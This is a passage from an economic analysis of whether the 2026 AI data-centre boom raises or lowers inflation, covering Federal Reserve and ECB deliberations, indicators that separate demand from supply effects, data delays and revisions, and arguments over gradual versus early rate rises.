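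Fed staff attributed the increase in inflation over the previous year mostly to past tariffs, energy and other costs linked to geopolitical events, and higher consumer technology prices caused by the AI buildout. They also had two figures for core PCE inflation in August, 3.4% under existing methods and 3.2% under a new method that the BEA was about to adopt. Under Taylor's rule, that difference changes the prescribed policy rate by 0.3 percentage points, more than the quarter point the committee was voting on.

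Several officials blamed data centres, by name or by implication, for higher prices. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, said in May that demand from AI investment was raising the prices of chips, equipment, software, construction labour, electricity and water. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said that AI was clearly affecting prices, though its effect on productivity was unclear. By the October meeting, many participants thought that the buildout was straining supply and raising the price of consumer technology, according to the minutes that Lichtenberg quotes. Several thought the pressure was spreading beyond the industries that data-centre construction affects directly.

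That last observation matters most for policy, because a central bank can disregard higher laptop prices but not a general rise in prices. The minutes don't record how officials separated AI's contribution from that of oil and tariffs, and the "vast majority" also blamed energy. Most officials judged wage growth consistent with 2% inflation, which counts against the idea that a wage-price spiral had begun.

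Almost all of them expected further rises to be appropriate. Fed governor Christopher Waller leaned towards a quarter-point rise in December and said the Fed should consider half a point if inflation was high. On 18 November, traders put the odds of a quarter-point rise at about 96%. Economists also expected one, with another likely in early 2027, according to International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026).

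The September projections imply a plan rather like Greenspan's. The median official expected a policy rate of 4.1% at the end of both 2026 and 2027, meaning one more quarter-point rise and then a pause. The same projections show PCE inflation falling from 3.7% to 2.3%, which would raise the real rate from 0.4% to 1.8% without further rate changes. The plan depends on a fall in inflation that had not begun by October, whereas inflation was already falling when the Fed chose to wait in the 1990s.

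### The task force on productivity and jobs

Warsh announced five task forces on 17 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). One is to assess the economic impact of AI and other general-purpose technologies. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the leaders of that task force as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive.

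All three have financial ties to the AI industry, which Senator Warnock's office objected to in its *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026). In July, Warsh responded to such criticism by saying he had looked for the best experts anywhere. The concern is reasonable because AI companies borrow heavily and would gain if the Fed came to believe that AI justified lower rates. However, Jones's academic work has often stressed that hard-to-automate tasks can hold back growth.

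At Jackson Hole, Warsh listed questions that he hoped the group would help to answer, including some about productivity and jobs and others about who keeps the gains. AI companies sell their models' output by the token, a small unit of text, and Warsh asked whether the price of older models would fall to the cost of running them. If it does, firms that use AI will have lower costs and may lower their prices. But if a few AI companies and chipmakers can keep prices high, productivity could improve with much less effect on inflation.

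He also said the recommendations would come later and would not affect current decisions. Fed staff have meanwhile begun to work through AI scenarios that range from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026).

### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) faces a different mix of forces. Its president, Christine Lagarde, acknowledged at the ECB's forum in Sintra that Europe lags in AI investment and has few of the leading companies, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026). Most policymakers there agreed that it would be risky to cut rates in anticipation of a productivity boom.

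The ECB raised its policy rate before the Fed's September meeting, citing inflation pressure from the conflict in the Middle East. The euro area has a much smaller AI boom than the United States, so the ECB's decision suggests that the energy shock might have led the Fed to raise rates even without data centres.

Productivity could eventually improve in Europe without a local investment boom first, because a German firm can rent an American AI model without anyone building a data centre in Germany. The ECB would then have a stronger case than the Fed for expecting AI to lower inflation. But if American companies charged European firms enough for the service, much of the gain would go abroad. Lane's condition about energy would also apply wherever the data centres were, since their owners would pass on the cost of power.

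## Which data could tell the two forces apart

In the Bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues explain how AI "blurs cyclical signals" and advise central banks to depend on the data, but they don't say which data might make the signals clearer. Soto and colleagues published a list of indicators in July 2026, ranging from the length of task an AI model can complete to the export price of Korean memory chips. But they chose those indicators to show how far AI has spread, and widespread AI is compatible with either higher or lower inflation.

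Better knowledge of AI itself might not help much either. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary on Warsh's task force, cites a survey by Karger and colleagues of economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy explained about 16% of the spread in their GDP forecasts, some 50 times as much as disagreement about what AI will be able to do. A central bank therefore needs economic measures that the demand and supply channels move in different directions.

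### The standard test

Economists usually separate demand from supply by looking at output and prices together. Firms sell more when either increases, but a rise in demand leads them to charge more, while a rise in supply leads them to charge less than they otherwise would.

The test works well for single products. Exports of AI goods have risen in both volume and price, which points to demand. Oil prices rose in March 2026 while tankers carried less oil, which points to a loss of supply.

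Statistical models apply the same idea to the whole economy through sign restrictions. The model forecasts output and inflation from past data and compares the forecasts with what happened. It then divides each surprise into a demand shock and a supply shock in many different ways. The economist keeps only the divisions in which demand moves output and prices in the same direction and supply moves them in opposite directions.

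The signs of the effects on output and inflation usually allow many ways to divide extra output between demand and supply. Suppose output is 1% above the forecast and inflation is exactly as forecast. If a demand shock that raises output by 1% adds 0.5 percentage points to inflation, and a supply shock of the same size lowers inflation by 0.5 points, each accounts for half of the extra output. If the demand shock adds only 0.25 points, demand accounts for two thirds. In both cases demand raises inflation and supply lowers it, so the signs alone don't tell the central bank how much of the extra output it can expect to last.

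AI makes the test even less reliable. In the St. Louis Fed's simulation, news of future productivity gains raises output and inflation together, so a model with sign restrictions would label it a demand shock. That label correctly describes price pressure this year, but a forecast based on it would miss the extra supply that arrives later. Adoption costs make a technological improvement look like an oil shock, because output falls and prices rise.

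When the demand and supply channels work at the same time, growth can be strong while inflation stays steady, as in the example above. A pure demand boom could produce the same figures if firms are slow to change their prices.

Researchers don't have to rely on the signs if they can identify news about AI another way. Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025), in *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, trained a program to pick out about 190,000 AI-related patents from some 550,000 filed in the UK since 1982. They removed the part of patent growth that past filings and Bank of England forecasts could predict, and treated the rest as news. A typical burst of news raised total factor productivity by up to 0.15%, output by 0.3% and investment by 0.6%. The effect on inflation was indistinguishable from zero at every horizon.

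Sign restrictions can't classify a pattern of higher output with flat inflation. The British data also end in 2022, before the data-centre boom, so they are better evidence on earlier software than on the spending of 2026. Several studies of news about technology in general found that such news lowered inflation sharply at first, but more recent ones found no clear effect.

### Eight indicators

Data on costs, job adverts and bond prices can provide information that output and inflation figures don't. The table shows the effect each channel would have on its own, and roughly how long after the event the US figures appear.

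| Indicator | Demand channel | Supply channel | Displacement channel | Delay | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit labour costs | Slow briefly, then speed up | Slow down or fall | Slow down as pay weakens | About six weeks | Busy staff look productive; machines' cost left out |
| Utilisation-adjusted productivity (TFP) | Little change | Rises | Little change | Two to three months | Revisions; uncounted spending on reorganisation |
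| Breadth of price rises | Spreads to items that use few chips | Narrows | Narrows | Two to four weeks | Tariffs and energy costs spread too |
| Productivity outside the technology sector | Rises briefly | Rises and stays up | Depends on whether sales hold up | Over a year for detailed data | Services are hard to measure |
| Profit margins | Widen while goods are scarce | Widen, then narrow with competition | Depends on whether pay or sales fall more | About two months | Tariffs and market power |
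| Vacancies | Rise | Unclear | Fall, or stay high if skills don't match | About five weeks | Adverts that firms don't mean to fill |
| Inflation-adjusted bond yields | Rise, mainly for the next few years | Rise far into the future if faster growth lasts | Fall | None | Government debt; demand for safe assets |
| Inflation expectations | Rise if policy lags | Steady or lower | Lower | None to a month | Petrol prices |

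Some combinations of rows nearly settle the question, though no single row does. When growth in unit labour costs slows and adjusted productivity is rising, the supply channel is probably the cause. If adjusted productivity is flat and vacancies are falling, pay growth is probably slowing because workers have less bargaining power. If adjusted productivity is flat but vacancies are rising, firms are getting more output from busy staff in a demand boom, and the slowdown in unit labour costs won't last.

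Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* (2026) reported in April that David Kelly of J.P. Morgan saw AI pushing up costs in three areas: electricity, memory chips and construction pay. Builders' wages had risen 4.3% in a year, against 3.5% for all workers. By the autumn, several Fed officials thought the pressure on prices was spreading beyond these areas.

Profit margins show how much of a productivity gain firms keep, which limits how much of it can lower prices. In Italy, AI raised labour productivity and profits at the firms that adopted it, according to *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Those firms also planned smaller price rises than other firms. They may be keeping part of the gain and passing on the rest, but planned price rises are weaker evidence of this than actual prices would be.

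Hours and pay may show the displacement channel earlier than job numbers do. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) built an index of uncertainty about AI from newspaper coverage. A jump in the index lowered share prices, hours worked and wages, and had smaller, briefer effects on employment and output. A central bank that watched only unemployment could miss much of the effect.

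Job vacancies are hard to interpret when workers' skills don't match the jobs on offer. Money and Banking therefore recommends data on how many people move into and out of work. These data can help distinguish a shortage of demand from a lasting change in the unemployment rate the economy can sustain.

Inflation-adjusted bond yields are available without delay, but both a demand boom and lasting faster growth can raise them. The maturities at which yields rise can help distinguish the two. Investors who expect the Fed to fight a two-year boom should demand higher real yields for those two years, while investors who expect decades of faster growth should also demand them for 2036 to 2046. A small rise doesn't disprove the boom, though, because demand for safe bonds may hold yields down.

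### When unit labour costs look better than they are

A simple calculation shows why unit labour costs need the adjustment for utilisation, or how hard firms are using their staff and machines. Suppose pay grows by 4% a year and measured productivity by 2.5%:

growth in unit labour costs = 4% − 2.5% = 1.5%

If firms passed on exactly that increase, inflation would be below a 2% target. But suppose one percentage point of the productivity growth comes from running existing capacity harder. Underlying productivity is then growing by only 1.5%, so underlying unit labour costs are growing by 4% − 1.5% = 2.5%, which is above the target.

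Once staff and machines are fully busy, growth in unit labour costs will rise from 1.5% to 2.5%, although pay is growing no faster. If demand later weakens and the extra effort disappears within a year, productivity will grow by just 0.5% that year and unit labour costs by 3.5%. Unit labour costs would then grow fastest as the economy slowed. A central bank that used 1.5% instead of 2.5% as its inflation measure in the Taylor rule would set its policy rate 1.5 percentage points too low.

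The adjustment can also be too large. Lenzu points out that AI may help firms use their capacity better, through improved scheduling, maintenance and delivery routes. If a factory runs for more hours because AI predicts breakdowns, that gain could last. An economist who attributed all of the extra use to strong demand would underestimate AI's effect on supply.

Unit labour costs also leave out the cost of the machines. Suppose a firm spends $60 on staff and $40 on everything else, then replaces $10 of staff time with servers that cost $9 a year. Its labour cost per unit falls by a sixth, but its total cost falls by only 1%. Lenzu therefore argues for watching the prices of all inputs, weighted by their share of costs. When firms replace workers with expensive equipment, falling unit labour costs could greatly overstate how far prices can fall.

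### Why the figures arrive late and then change

Figures for productivity outside the technology sector are among the slowest to arrive. Detailed US figures on output, inputs and productivity by industry for 2024 came out only in April 2026, according to BEA (2026). With the same delay, a central bank that waited for these figures would not learn what happened to productivity in 2026 until spring 2028. BEA's *Latest Research* describes work by Jang and Samuels that extends these annual figures to quarterly ones for 63 industries, which could shorten the wait.

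Soto and colleagues offer a faster approximation. They group industries by exposure to AI, with information, finance and professional services at the top and others such as construction and transport at the bottom, and calculate output per hour for each group. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed group, but the trends have stayed fairly consistent over time, so the gap can't yet be attributed to AI. A widening gap would be better evidence of an effect.

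Even that gap could be misleading in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. If AI lets an accountant serve the same clients for half the fee, revenue halves. Unless the price index captures the whole fall in fees, statisticians will record part of it as lost output, and the supply channel will look weakest in the services where it is lowering prices most.

The results also depend on when researchers assume that AI use began. Highfill and Samuels' *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* links AI to higher productivity in its main model, but the link becomes less robust under a different assumption about timing. Money and Banking notes that US output per hour began to speed up before AI investment did, so the new equipment can't have caused the first part of the improvement.

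Official estimates of the output gap have an even worse record. Money and Banking compared the first estimate with the current one for 111 quarters since 1993. The average revision was 1.2 percentage points, enough to change the interest rate implied by Taylor's rule by 0.6 points. In 21 of those quarters, output that first seemed to be below potential now appears to have been above it, or the reverse.

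These errors lasted for years. From 2002 to 2014, every first estimate was too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average. The errors then changed direction for five years, and changed back in 2021, when output seemed to be below potential but was above it. Averaging a few quarters doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction. Economists' estimates of potential output eventually catch up with a one-time gain, but they can lag for years behind a change in the growth rate, as they did in the 1970s, and a lasting AI boom would be such a change.

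The most useful data would link a firm's use of AI to its prices, staff numbers and output, but nobody can make that link yet. The Census Bureau asks firms about their use of AI every two weeks, in a survey that covers 1.2 million businesses, and Money and Banking calls for the statistical agencies to link the answers to those other data. Researchers could then check whether a firm that adopts AI starts selling more at lower prices, which would be direct evidence of the supply channel.

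### Estimating AI's share of inflation

Goldman's estimates cover only chips, software and electricity. A statistical model could in principle cover every route from AI to inflation at once. Abo-Zaid (2026) attempted this in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, an April working paper at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), revised in May.

Abo-Zaid built a quarterly index of US AI activity from technology investment, the accumulated stock of technology and related capital, data-centre construction and AI patents. Abo-Zaid then used a regression to estimate how much inflation has typically changed when the index changed. Multiplying that estimate by the actual change in the index gives AI's contribution to inflation in each quarter.

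The broad index implies that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to inflation on average, but the result depends heavily on the method and the measure of AI. The table gives average contributions to the GDP deflator, a price index for everything produced in the United States, in percentage points. The samples run from 2007 or 2014 to 2025.

| Measure of AI | Simple regression | With controls for energy, tariffs and other factors | Effects added up over several quarters |
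|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Broad index | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Data centres | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Investment, including data centres | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Stock of capital | 1.14 | 1.23 | 3.52 |

A fourth method gives 0.43 points for the broad index, more than twice the figure from the simple regression.

The largest estimate, a contribution of 3.5 points, can't be right, because US prices on this measure rose by a little over 2% a year in the period and would have had to fall by more than 1% a year without AI. The stock of technology capital grows almost continuously, so a regression can easily attribute inflation to it that has other causes. Much of that capital also had little to do with AI before 2022. A strong economy raises both investment and inflation, so the two can move together even if neither causes the other.

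Abo-Zaid reports that investment contributed positively to inflation in 95.7% of quarters, with or without the controls. Some of this apparent robustness is automatic, because whenever the estimated link is positive, the figure is just the share of quarters in which investment rose. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they reflect how much the index varied but treat its estimated link with inflation as exact. If the index grew by the same amount every quarter, the interval would have zero width, however weak the evidence for the link.

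Abo-Zaid's April version describes the individual measures as growth rates and the May revision describes them as standardised changes, yet the main estimates are identical to three decimal places. At least one description probably doesn't match the calculation. Abo-Zaid presents the results as associations rather than causal effects, and they can't support a stronger claim.

Comparisons between industries have found both faster and slower price growth where AI exposure or use is higher. Abo-Zaid found that after late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries whose tasks were more exposed to AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, compared 61 industries using US national accounts. In the 25% of industries that reported using AI most, prices rose about 2 percentage points a year more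 slowly than in the other industries in 2022 and 2023, after adjusting for earlier differences.

The period could explain much of that second result. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and prices jumped that year in energy and food, industries that make little use of AI. Highfill and Samuels make no causal claim. Swedroe describes a European study by Borowski, Fidrmuc and Jaworski that used Eurostat figures for AI use in 2024. According to Abo-Zaid, it also linked AI to lower producer-price inflation. Firms that use AI may well be cutting costs while data-centre construction raises prices elsewhere. A comparison between industries would miss any price pressure that affected all of them equally.

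Another approach is to subtract the estimated effects of known shocks from inflation. In mid-2026 David Mericle of Goldman Sachs estimated that tariffs, the war and AI together had added a little more than one point to PCE inflation, which would otherwise have been reasonably close to 2%. If he is right, excess demand elsewhere in the economy was adding little at the time. But errors in any of the three estimates also affect the remainder. If each estimate was 0.2 points too high, underlying inflation would be 0.6 points higher than it seemed, an error larger than most estimates of AI's whole effect.

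### Small steps or early action

Central banks have to set interest rates before these disagreements are settled. The Bulletin's advice to move gradually resembles economist William Brainard's 1967 argument about a policymaker who knows what outcome to aim for but is unsure how strongly the policy works.

Suppose inflation is one point too high, and a one-point rise in the policy rate lowers it by 0.5 points on average. With no uncertainty, the central bank should raise the rate by 2 points. Now suppose the effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. A bigger rate rise then also makes the result less predictable. If the bank wants to minimise the average squared miss, which gives large misses extra weight, the best increase is:

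0.5 ÷ (0.5² + 0.25²) = 1.6 points

The bank accepts that inflation will probably stay 0.2 points too high to reduce the risk of a large mistake. Brainard's argument is about the size of the response, not about spreading it over more meetings, which is another common meaning of "gradual".

AI also leaves central banks unsure of the state of the economy, which is a slightly different reason for caution. Suppose a new estimate puts output 2% above potential, but later revisions usually remove about half of such a gap. The bank should respond as if output were 1% above potential, which under Taylor's rule means adding 0.5 percentage points to the policy rate instead of a full point. Money and Banking warns that a full response would be reacting to noise.

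Rules that respond to changes in output instead of its level, such as those Orphanides and Williams proposed, avoid some of this noise. Orphanides found that errors in early estimates of the change in the output gap were about a tenth as large as errors in estimates of its level. But such a rule still needs an estimate of trend growth. If AI raised trend growth from 2% to 3% a year and the central bank didn't notice, it would wrongly conclude that the output gap was rising by one percentage point a year and keep raising rates in response to an improvement in supply.

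The case for acting early depends on what happens to inflation expectations while the central bank waits. Suppose the policy rate is 4% and people expect inflation of 2.5%, so the real rate is 1.5%. If a long boom leads them to expect 3%, the real rate falls to 1% without any decision by the central bank. Even after a quarter-point rise, policy would then be looser than before expectations rose. In May, Musalem said that longer-term inflation expectations in the United States had been rising slowly, and that the real policy rate was already below what Fed officials consider neutral.

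The central bank may also learn very little by waiting. After a year, it will have four new productivity figures, which statisticians will revise, and no detailed industry data for that year. If people start to doubt the inflation target in the meantime, the bank will have given up credibility for a small amount of information.

Uncertainty about how long inflation will last can call for a larger response than certainty would. Suppose a one-point overshoot, if left alone, is equally likely to fall to half a point next year or stay at one point. The average overshoot is 0.75 points, and the average squared miss is 0.625. If the bank knew the overshoot would be 0.75, the squared miss would be about 0.56. Not knowing whether inflation will persist makes leaving it alone more harmful on average, so Brainard's result doesn't cover every kind of uncertainty.

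Acting early is also risky, because the bank may tighten just as new supply arrives. Money and Banking treats this risk as equally real and recommends caution until the evidence distinguishes between the possible paths, then quick and decisive moves. It adds that the Fed should name in advance the evidence that would change its mind and report on it regularly. Inflation expectations would be a sensible first choice, because the data arrive almost at once and the case against small steps depends on them. The Fed can wait for better productivity data if long-term expectations are steady, but not if they keep rising after petrol prices have settled.
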